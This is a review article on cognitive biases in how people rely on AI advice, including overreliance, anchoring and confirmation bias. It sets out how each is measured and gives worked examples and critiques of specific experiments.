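# Cognitive biases in the use of AI advice, and whether structured reasoning aids reduce them

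## Taking advice from an AI: what counts as an error and how it is measured

People now take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) about medical scans, loan applications and weekend trips. The AI offers an answer, an estimate or a recommendation, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. Psychologists and computer scientists have described several ways these decisions go wrong. People may keep their own estimate close to the AI's figure because they saw that figure first (anchoring), follow a machine's output instead of checking other information (automation bias), or accept advice with little scrutiny because it fits what they already think (confirmation bias).

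Designers, teachers and regulators have proposed remedies. Some show the AI's reasoning or lay out arguments in a structure. Others make users think before they see the advice, or explain why they agree with it. A remedy may help people tell right advice from wrong, or it may only make them more or less willing to accept all advice. An experiment's definition of error determines whether it can separate these two effects, and researchers have not agreed on a definition.

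### One hundred cases

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Researchers took this design from older work on human advice, where they call it the judge-advisor system. Here the person is the judge, who makes the final decision, and the AI is the advisor.

Suppose a person answers 100 questions that each have two possible answers, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. The person gets 60 right alone, and the AI gets 80 right.

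| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | Final answer matches the AI | Final answer goes against the AI | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 82 | 18 | 74 |

Overreliance is accepting wrong advice. The AI was wrong 20 times, and the person ended up with its answer in 14 of those cases. Underreliance is rejecting right advice when one's own answer is wrong, which happened in 12 of 30 possible cases. Discrimination is the rate of accepting right advice minus the rate of accepting wrong advice. The person accepted right advice in 68 of 80 cases (85%) and wrong advice in 14 of 20 (70%), so discrimination was 15 percentage points.

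The person could have scored most of those 15 points without judging any advice. Had they never looked at the AI's answers, they would still have agreed with 50 of the 80 right ones (62.5%) and 10 of the 20 wrong ones (50%), for a score of 12.5 points. The 40 disagreements are more informative. In those, the person took right advice 18 times out of 30 (60%) and wrong advice 4 times out of 10 (40%), a discrimination of 20 points.

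Studies differ on whether to count cases where the person already agreed with the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three schemes. Ten experiments took what the review calls the traditional view, counting any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even when the person had already made the same mistake. Another ten counted only disagreements. The last two measured whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the decision. The person in the table overrelies 70% of the time on the traditional count and 40% if only disagreements matter, so percentages from different studies may not be comparable.

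### Giving up a wrong answer and keeping a right one

The scheme that looks only at disagreements comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Their objection to the traditional count is that it cannot show whether the AI talked someone into a mistake or merely confirmed one. They propose two measures:

- Relative AI reliance = cases in which a person gives up a wrong first answer for right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice.
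- Relative self-reliance = cases in which a person keeps a right first answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice.

In the table these come to 18/30 and 6/10, or 60% each. Neither number is very informative alone, because a person can score high on self-reliance just by being stubborn, or on AI reliance just by being credulous. Their sum minus 100% is more informative because it equals discrimination among disagreements (60% + 60% − 100% = 20 points). Someone who settles every disagreement by tossing a coin scores zero on average, even if the coin is biased.

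Schemmer and colleagues first used the measures in an experiment where 200 people each judged 16 hotel reviews with AI advice. Half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although it was right on 86% of reviews in general. Highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

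In Schemmer and colleagues' study, the group without highlights accepted right advice 29.6% of the time and wrong advice 28.1% of the time, which suggests that people mostly kept their first answers whatever the AI said. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the group's high self-reliance as a sign that its members could recognise wrong advice. With highlights, the gap between the two acceptance rates was about 8 points, a gain of about 7. But each of the four rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gain calculated from all four is at best weak evidence that highlights helped people tell right advice from wrong.

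Both measures need a first answer, given before the person sees the AI's advice, and asking for one has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many real decisions people see the AI's recommendation from the start, and that people who have committed to an answer may stick to it. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review nonetheless asked for a first answer.

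### When accepting a wrong answer is a mistake

If the person in the table could not tell when the AI was wrong, their best policy would be to follow it every time. They would get 80 answers right, but they would also accept wrong advice 20 times, the highest overreliance possible. The person in the table, who resisted some of that wrong advice, got 74 right. Schemmer and colleagues note that if an AI's errors have no pattern a human could spot, people should always follow it when it is better than they are on average and never when it is worse.

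To call a decision biased, we have to show that it departs from a stated standard, and that standard has to be based on what the person could have known at the time. Accepting a wrong answer is therefore not in itself a bias, since a patient who follows a good doctor will sometimes follow a bad recommendation.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a standard for how much people should rely on AI advice. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the human's answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and chooses the one with the higher expected payoff. The reliance level is the probability of following the AI when the two answers differ. People over-rely on the AI if their reliance level is above the rational decision-maker's, and under-rely if it is below.

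This definition reverses the verdict on the person in the table. If each case contains enough clues to settle the disagreement, the rational decision-maker sides with the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements (75%) and gets 90 answers right, missing only the ten cases in which both answers are wrong. The person sided with the AI in only 22 of the 40 (55%), and so under-relies on it, despite accepting 14 of its 20 wrong answers. Guo and colleagues find the same contradiction in published research. Human-AI teams often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, while the case-by-case count suggests too much.

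Their framework also splits the shortfall in two. Let R be the rational decision-maker's score (90), B the person's actual score (74), and Rₘ the best score anyone could reach while siding with the AI exactly as often as the person did. With 22 acceptances to spend, the rational decision-maker would spend them all on right advice, so Rₘ = 50 + 22 + 10 = 82. Then:

- Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ)/Δ
- Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B)/Δ

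Δ is the rational decision-maker's gain over always following the better of the two advisers, here 90 − 80 = 10. The person missed 16 right answers, 8 by accepting advice too rarely and 8 by accepting it in the wrong cases, so each loss is 8/10.

Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations improved answers when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this caused very little of the loss in performance, nearly all of which was discrimination loss.

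The standard is demanding. It assumes a rational decision-maker who knows how the AI's successes and failures are distributed, which nobody new to a system does. When every case is a different text, researchers have to estimate the ideal score because no case repeats. Guo and colleagues' main estimate is as high as the data allow, though a more cautious estimate led them to the same conclusions. Discrimination loss is therefore better read as room for improvement than as a measure of irrationality.

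### How an aid can cut overreliance without improving judgement

The next table gives the same person, on the same 100 questions, four different aids.

| | Wrong advice accepted in disagreements | Right advice accepted in disagreements | Discrimination | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 4 of 10 | 18 of 30 | 20 points | 74 |
| Aid A: the person halves all switching | 2 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 10 points | 67 |
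| Aid B: the person rejects everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 | 0 points | 60 |
| Aid C: the person accepts everything | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 0 points | 80 |
| Aid D: the person judges advice better | 2 of 10 | 24 of 30 | 60 points | 82 |

If a study reported only how often people abandoned a right answer because of the AI's advice, aids A and D would look equally good, since both halve that figure, and B would look better than either. Yet A and B leave people worse off than having no aid. Final accuracy can also mislead, because aid C comes close to aid D even though the person using C has stopped judging anything.

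Schoeffer and colleagues work out the general rule for two-option tasks in which people see the AI's answer at once and either accept it or choose the opposite. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, accepting everything gives 70% accuracy. Rejecting everything removes all overreliance and gives 30%. For people who cannot tell right advice from wrong, expected accuracy depends only on how much they accept:

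final accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

where A is the share of advice accepted and p is the AI's accuracy. At A = 70% and p = 70% this gives 58%. Accuracy rises with every extra acceptance so long as the AI beats chance, so how often the AI errs changes what an aid appears to be worth.

They add two hypothetical aids, both of which raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with this same AI. With the first, people accept 30% of the advice, down from 50%, and everything they accept is right. With the second, they accept 90%, and every rejection is a mistake. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the two aids.

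A composite score for reliance on AI advice can rise even when people are no better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice that an AI drew from more than one kind of input. Adding explanations raised a score for "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice to a similar degree, and the paper warns against taking the higher score as evidence that people had become better at telling the two apart.

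### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

Many studies use people's stated trust in an AI to predict what they will do. Trust is an attitude, a belief that the system will help, while reliance is the act of following its advice. Overtrust, believing an AI is more reliable than it is, may or may not lead to overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do, which is why Schoeffer and colleagues argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

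The trust people report in an AI is only loosely linked to how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust and reliance questionnaire correlated with how often people followed the AI at r = .425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. In the hotel-review experiment, the highlights changed behaviour, but average trust stayed about the same, at 4.45 without them and 4.40 with them on a seven-point scale.

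In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with help from an AI assistant. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Some of its recommendations broke a stated requirement, such as by offering installation in two weeks when the deadline was one. Participants who had answered questions accepted more of the sound recommendations without changes (76%, against 61%), but also more of the faulty ones (52%, against 39%). They also spent less time reading, a mean of 55 seconds against 81. General trust in the assistant did not differ between the two groups.

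The gap in acceptance between sound and faulty recommendations was 22 points without the questions and 24 with them, so the questions made people more accepting but barely better at telling the two apart. Zheng and colleagues do not call any of this overreliance or underreliance, because a participant might ask for a change as a matter of taste. The same problem affects most everyday uses of AI, where there is no set of correct answers to check against.

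### Fast and slow thinking

Many proposed remedies rest on a view of the mind that Daniel Kahneman popularized in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Fast thinking is automatic and effortless, and it relies on rules of thumb such as "the system is usually right". Slow thinking is deliberate and takes effort. On this account, people accept wrong advice because they reach a decision through fast thinking before slow thinking begins, so an aid should interrupt them.

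This model is rough, because speed, effort and awareness do not always go together, and people can use slow thinking to defend a first impression as easily as to test it. Another explanation of the same behaviour is that people have limited time and attention, and may skip checking when a task demands more than they have. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) draw on research that takes this view in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Raees and Papangelis likewise describe evidence that people overrely less when a right answer is worth more to them. If skipping the check is a sensible way to save time and effort, then forcing people to slow down uses up what they were reasonably saving, and making advice easier to check could work better. The two explanations often predict the same acceptance rates, so it is hard to tell which is right from an experiment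 that measures only reliance.

### Estimates, and the opposite error

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way toward the advice. Researchers then use the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who puts the chance of rain at 40%, hears 80% from an AI and settles on 50% has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points between their first estimate and the AI's, which is a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it outright.

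People usually move less than halfway toward the advice they receive, a preference for their own estimate that psychologists call egocentric discounting. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. But Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a mean weight of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves 30% of the way, or from someone who ignores the advice seven times in ten and adopts it fully the other three. In their study, 89 people estimated proportions of coloured dots with a machine's help, and most compromised between their own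 estimate and the machine's.

The weight on advice measures how far someone moved towards it, but not how far they should have moved, which depends on the adviser's accuracy. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* compares participants' behaviour with the accuracy they could have reached by combining their own judgement with the adviser's well. Advice helped them, but they missed an average of 13% of the possible gain. They were biased in the strict sense towards taking too little advice, favouring their own judgement even when the adviser was just as accurate and despite receiving feedback on every trial.

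People have a second reason to reject advice when it comes from a machine. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied people who had money at stake when choosing between a statistical forecasting rule and a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the rule faster than in the human after watching both make the same mistake. Those who had seen the rule perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human. An aid that works by exposing an AI's mistakes could cause the same reaction, and the aid would still look successful in a study that measured only overreliance.

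## Anchoring on the AI's answer

People who see the AI's figure before making their own estimate may stay too close to it. Psychologists call this anchoring, where the first value someone sees pulls their judgement toward it more than it deserves as evidence. People who write down their own estimate before seeing advice usually move too little toward the advice.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, gave the classic demonstration of anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel landed on 10 and 45% when it landed on 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

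An anchor can also come from a person's own half-finished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product whose correct value is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 when the problem was written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, but only 512 when the same numbers were in ascending order, where the first few steps give a smaller result.

### Why anchors work

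Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move in the direction they think is right, and stop too soon. Later versions of this account add that people stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka might start at 0°C, because water freezes there, and lower the guess only until it seems plausible.

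Strack and Mussweiler proposed a different account, selective accessibility, in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* (1997). Asking someone whether a house is worth more or less than 400,000 brings to mind reasons it might be worth that much, such as a new kitchen. Those reasons are still in mind when the person names a price.

The two accounts point to different remedies. More time should help if people stop adjusting too soon, but if they are working from a one-sided set of reasons, it may only give them more reasons on the same side.

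Both accounts have failed some experimental tests. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of the main findings supporting the selective recall account. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no sign that time pressure strengthens anchoring. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either double or about half the true length. The high hints raised estimates by an average of 1,567 km, but a two-minute limit did not significantly increase the effect.

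That is weaker evidence against insufficient adjustment than it seems. People with the time limit worked about twice as fast, but they did not report feeling more hurried. In two of the other studies, anchoring was weak or absent, so extra time had little anchoring to reduce.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, tracked people's eyes while they made estimates. When people saw an anchor, their eyes jumped around more and they spent less time looking at the relevant material, which Yu and colleagues read as a search for evidence that fitted the anchor. Anchors further from the truth led to slower answers and wider pupils, which are signs of the effort that adjustment would take. Both kinds of evidence are indirect, and spending less time on the material might just mean that people took less care. The anchor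 had no clear effect on estimates of the price of toilet paper, probably because participants already knew roughly what it costs.

### When moving toward the AI is learning

An AI's estimate usually contains relevant information, so ignoring it can be an error. In the anchoring experiment that used a wheel of fortune, by contrast, the number was unrelated to the question about the United Nations, so any influence it had on people's answers was an error.

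Suppose someone thinks a house is worth 300,000 and is typically off by 60,000. An AI's estimate is 400,000, and it is typically off by 40,000. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the AI is:

(own error)² ÷ [(own error)² + (AI's error)²] = 60² ÷ (60² + 40²) ≈ 0.69

"Typical error" here means the standard deviation, and the formula gives the weight *w* that minimises the expected squared error of the blend, (1 − *w*)² × 60² + *w*² × 40² (in thousands). The person should therefore move 69% of the way and settle near 369,000. Because the blend has a typical error of about 33,000, smaller than that of either estimate alone, moving that far is not a bias even if the house later sells for 300,000.

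Now suppose the person saw the AI's figure first, and this raised their own estimate to 360,000. If they apply the same rule without noticing the shift, they end up at about 388,000. They have counted the AI's figure twice, once in their own estimate and again when they apply the rule, so its actual weight in the final estimate is about 0.88.

Researchers cannot detect this double counting from the weight on advice. If they recorded 360,000 as the first estimate, they would find that the person moved 69% of the remaining distance, which looks ideal. To detect the mistake, they need an estimate made before the AI's figure appears. Some proposed remedies hold back the AI's answer for the same reason.

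The person may also be overconfident, because 360,000 and 400,000 look like two opinions that nearly agree. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people are more confident when their sources agree, even though sources that repeat each other predict less well than independent ones.

Double counting does little damage in this example. It raises the typical error from 33,000 to 36,000, which is still lower than the AI's 40,000. Someone who moved only 37% of the way toward the AI's answer, the average Bailey and colleagues found for advisers with a neutral description, would do worse, with a typical error of about 41,000. But if the person were typically off by 40,000 and the AI by 60,000, the same initial pull would produce a typical error of about 45,000, and the person would have done better to ignore the AI.

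The formula also holds only if the errors are unrelated, and they often won't be, since a person and an AI may both look at the same recent sales. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI would be 0.86 and the best answer would be 386,000, almost exactly the anchored person's final answer. We therefore can't diagnose anchoring from a final answer unless we also know how accurate the person and the AI each are and how often they make the same mistakes.

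### The order test

Researchers can test for anchoring by varying when people see the AI's answer. Once someone has all the information, the order in which it arrived should not affect their answer. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds, and the product is the same in any order. A researcher could show one group the details of a house and then the AI's estimate of its price, show another group the same information in reverse, and compare the final prices the two groups give. If people who saw the AI's estimate first end up closer to it, the order affected their answers.

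People who ignore the AI in both orders pass this test, so it cannot show whether they gave the AI the right weight. A difference between the groups also doesn't show which one was closer to the best answer. The test also works only if the order itself carries no information, and a user could reasonably think that a figure is at the top of the page because the designers vouch for it.

Most experiments on AI advice make other comparisons:

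| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| With the AI's answer or without it | The AI influenced people, which may be learning |
| More or less time, with the AI's answer visible | Time changed people's answers, perhaps by improving their own judgement |
| A high random number or a low one | Anchoring, because the number carries no information |
| The AI's answer before or after the same information | An effect of order, if the researchers compare final answers |

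### Rastogi's model and the effect of extra time

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, wrote anchoring into Bayes' rule. This is earlier work, and its AI was a simple statistical model, but recent studies still draw on it. For a yes-or-no question, the model is:

final odds = (evidence from the case)^α × (evidence from the AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each piece of evidence enters as a ratio: how likely it would be if the answer were yes, divided by how likely it would be if the answer were no. A rational person has all three exponents equal to 1. In anchoring β is above 1, so the AI's answer counts for too much. (In confirmation bias the excess weight falls on the person's prior belief, and γ is above 1.)

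Suppose a student seems equally likely to pass or fail before we see their record. The record favours a pass by 3 to 1, but an AI that is right two times in three predicts a fail, which is evidence of 2 to 1 the other way. The odds of a pass are then 3 × ½ = 1.5, so a rational person predicts a pass. A person with β = 2 counts the AI's evidence twice, which makes the odds 3 × (½)² = 0.75, so they follow the AI and predict a fail.

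But following the AI does not prove that β is above 1. Someone with no bias in the exponents who believes the AI is 85% accurate should treat its prediction as evidence of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, and would also predict a fail. Rastogi and colleagues told their participants that the AI was 85% accurate. In the test in their first experiment, the predictions participants saw were right only 58% of the time, so anyone who believed the stated figure had a good reason to agree too often.

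In that experiment, 47 online workers practised on 15 students and then predicted whether 36 others would pass, using ten facts about each student and the AI's prediction. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions. Participants disagreed with these 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per student and 67% when they had 25. Disagreement on the other cases, where the AI was mostly right, stayed near 10%, so the extra time seems to have helped people spot wrong predictions rather than made them more sceptical of all predictions. However, nobody worked without the AI, so the extra time may have weakened an anchor or may just have let people finish reading the ten facts.

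A second experiment, with 479 people, included a group that worked alone. The most telling cases were those in which the AI was wrong and its own confidence was low:

| Group | Time on these cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI, more time and a label showing its confidence | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

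Extra time alone barely helped. Adding the confidence label helped more, but no group saw the label without the extra time, so the improvement may have come from the label alone or from the two together. A low-confidence label is also new evidence about the advice, so people who gave the AI less weight after seeing it may have been learning from that evidence rather than overcoming an anchor. Across all cases, every group, including the people working alone, scored between 61% and 62%, because the AI's correct predictions helped people about as much as its wrong ones hurt them.

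### Checking answers the AI has already filled in

Often the AI fills in an answer and a person only checks it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the figures themselves but presented them as the AI's. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

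Every participant saw a suggested figure, so the study cannot show how many of these mistakes people would have made without one. The low score on the reporting rules suggests that some of the mistakes came from the difficulty of the task rather than from the suggestion.

Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. This group rejected fewer figures, letting more errors through but also wrongly rejecting fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other participants, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for other factors. They rejected fewer figures because changing them took extra work, though the result looks like anchoring on the filled-in value.

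Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with less favourable views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Neither a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference.

Experts move toward an AI's estimates too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In a statistical model of the later answers, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the specialist's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. The weight of the AI's estimate was 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with a ten-second countdown.

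Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect and note that it exceeds the weight people usually give advice. But the specialists' average error also fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, as we would expect if they were learning from the AI.

The 0.44 may also overstate the AI's influence. A specialist who misjudges an image may judge it more accurately two weeks later, and so come closer to an accurate AI's estimate, without seeing that estimate. A group that did both rounds without the AI would have shown how much of the movement happened this way.

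Specialists' average error was smaller with the AI, but their decisions were no better at the cut-off that matters for DNA sequencing, which requires at least 25% of the cells to be tumour cells. In 560 judgements made with the AI, following it moved specialists to the right side of the cut-off 29 times and to the wrong side 38 times.

In yes-or-no decisions, a recommendation can change how much evidence people want before they decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared an AI design built around recommendations with one built around hypotheses in an experiment with 290 people. It used signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people distinguish cases and how much evidence they require. Performance was the same with both designs, but people who got recommendations required less evidence and made a different mix of errors, and experts were as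 susceptible as novices. Requiring less evidence can be reasonable, because a recommendation from a reliable AI is itself evidence.

### Showing the AI's answer first or last

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, came close to running the order test. They asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products on five-point scales after reading the product description, and again after reading each of an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of four actual reviews. Half the participants saw the summary first. The summaries moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points in their direction when they came first and 0.4 when they came second. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

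Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchored on whichever source they saw first. But they measured how much ratings changed after each source, not how final ratings differed between the two orders. A rational reader may also change their rating less after a summary that follows four reviews, because by then they know more about the product. And reviews that contradicted the summary changed ratings more than reviews that agreed with it, so they may have cancelled the summary's initial effect.

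Participants were poor judges of what had influenced them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. Varying the order in which people see the summary and the reviews is therefore a more reliable test of anchoring than asking them whether they were anchored.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison. The researchers showed 312 people an anchor either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. They then divided the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so 0 means the estimate matched the anchor and 1 means it was as far from the anchor as the true value was. People stayed closer to the anchor when they saw it first, with an average of 0.51, compared with 0.68 when they saw it last. The paper gives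 the size of this effect as 0.52 standard deviations, although its own averages and spreads imply nearly 0.8. The experiment tested anchors in general, and an AI's estimate may have a stronger effect because people have a reason to believe it.

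## Confirmation bias when the AI agrees or disagrees

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour what one already believes when handling evidence. People may look mainly for evidence that fits their belief (search), read ambiguous evidence as supporting it (interpretation), and give supporting evidence more weight than equally good evidence against it (weighting). A doctor who suspects pneumonia might order only the tests that could confirm it, see pneumonia in a blurred X-ray, and give little weight to a normal blood count.

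Confirmation bias occurs when a belief the person held before seeing the AI's answer affects how they treat that answer. It is easy to confuse with anchoring, in which the person sees the AI's answer first and it pulls their judgement toward it, because both can leave people holding on to an early impression despite evidence against it.

### Recording what people thought first

Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that many studies of medical diagnosis cannot separate the two biases. Their main example is an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues, in which a patient's suggestion of a serious illness influenced physicians' diagnoses. The suggestion may have shifted the physicians' first impressions, which would be anchoring, or given them a hypothesis that they then looked for reasons to believe, which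 would be confirmation bias. Either is possible because the researchers did not record what the physicians suspected before the suggestion.

Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment in which physicians would state a suspected diagnosis either before or after receiving a cue. The cue would either have no medical meaning, such as "you are the 47th patient today", or point to an illness, such as a patient's own guess. If the cue is meaningless, any difference between the two orders would be pure anchoring. If it is meaningful, the comparison would show whether a suggestion affects physicians differently when they already have a hypothesis.

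The half of the design that uses the meaningless cue may show little effect. A number can shift an estimate of a price or a percentage, but "47th" doesn't obviously suggest any particular illness to a physician. Recording physicians' first opinions is more useful for research on AI, because researchers can then compare how people treat the same answer when it agrees with them and when it doesn't. But this doesn't show how people searched for evidence, so Martínez and Martínez recommend also recording which tests physicians order.

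How distinct anchoring is from confirmation bias depends partly on why anchors work. If an anchor brings to mind reasons that fit it, as the selective accessibility account holds, anchoring also involves a one-sided search for support. Martínez and Martínez still think the distinction matters in practice. They argue that a delay or a second reference point might weaken an anchor, while someone attached to a belief may need to look deliberately for evidence against it.

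### Rejecting advice for good reasons

People who reject an AI's answer because it contradicts them may be right to do so. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure, with good grounds, that a patient has condition A rather than condition B. The doctor consults an AI that is right 80% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to the doctor's. The doctor's initial odds on A are 9 to 1, and the AI's answer multiplies the odds on whichever condition it names by 4. If the AI agrees, the odds on A rise to 36 to 1. If it disagrees, they fall to 2.25 to 1, which still favours A. An unbiased doctor in this position would therefore accept the AI's diagnosis only when it agreed with their own.

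In Rastogi and colleagues' version of Bayes' rule, confirmation bias means giving one's prior belief an exponent above 1. With an exponent of 1.5, the doctor treats odds of 9 to 1 as if they were 27 to 1:

| | Confidence in A at the start | After the AI agrees | After the AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased doctor | 90% | 97% | 69% |
| Biased doctor | 90% | 99% | 87% |

Both doctors choose A every time, so researchers who recorded only their choices could not tell them apart. The bias would matter once more evidence came in. If a second, equally reliable opinion also favoured B, only the unbiased doctor would switch to B.

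It can also be rational to trust an AI more because it agrees. Suppose the same doctor doesn't know whether an AI is right 90% of the time or no better than a coin toss, and thinks the two equally likely. One agreement should raise the chance that it is the 90% accurate system from 50% to 62%, and one disagreement should instead lower it to 26%.

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) showed mental-health professionals and psychology students recommendations from a mock AI that assessed and triaged patients. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when they matched their own first diagnosis, and those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't match. An unbiased clinician would respond the same way, so this pattern, which Bashkirova and Krpan call confirmation bias, is not enough to show bias.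 Whether participants favoured their own diagnoses too much depends on how accurate those diagnoses were, which can't be judged from the expertise they claimed.

To show confirmation bias, researchers need to keep the quality of the advice the same and vary only whether it agrees with the person's first answer. They could tell people how accurate the AI is, ask how likely each answer is before and after the advice, and check whether agreement raises the odds of the first answer by the same factor that disagreement lowers them. They could also use a weak, randomly assigned hint to create the first belief, so that nobody has good grounds for defending it. Where there are correct answers, they could check whether people resist wrong advice more than right advice, since someone who resists both equally is not drawing on real knowledge of the case.

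### Pathologists whose errors the AI shared

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for confirmation bias using the pathology design described earlier. Specialists estimated tumour-cell percentages alone and later with an AI, half the time against a countdown. To study "false confirmation", in which a wrong AI backs up a wrong expert, the researchers analysed only cases where the specialist's final estimate was off by more than five percentage points.

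Their first analysis found that the further the AI's estimate was from a specialist's first one, the further the final estimate was from the AI's. Each extra point of distance at the start went with about 0.61 points at the end. But someone who always moves 39% of the way toward the AI, whether it agrees with them or not, would leave exactly 61% of the distance. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed weight could produce this result, so they ran a second analysis that compared close and distant advice:

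| | AI within 15 points of the first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgements | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of the specialist's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average reliance (0 = ignored the AI, 1 = adopted its figure) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that specialists gave the AI more weight when it agreed with them, but they selected the agreement and disagreement cases differently. The agreement group included only cases where the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. Specialists who adopted the AI's figure stayed in this group, while those who moved away from it toward the truth could drop out. In the disagreement group, specialists who followed an accurate AI reached an accurate estimate and dropped out, while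 those who ignored it stayed in. This selection would make the AI's weight look higher when it agreed and lower when it disagreed, even if specialists had treated all its advice alike.

The specialists may also have had good reason to discount advice that was far from their own figure. The AI was very accurate on only about half of the images, and the specialists could look for its mistakes by displaying the cells it had counted.

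The specialists' higher confidence when the AI agreed is not clearly a bias either, because a matching estimate is a reason to feel surer, and they could not know that both estimates were wrong in these cases. That confidence still puts patients at risk, because a doctor who feels sure of a wrong estimate is less likely to check it.

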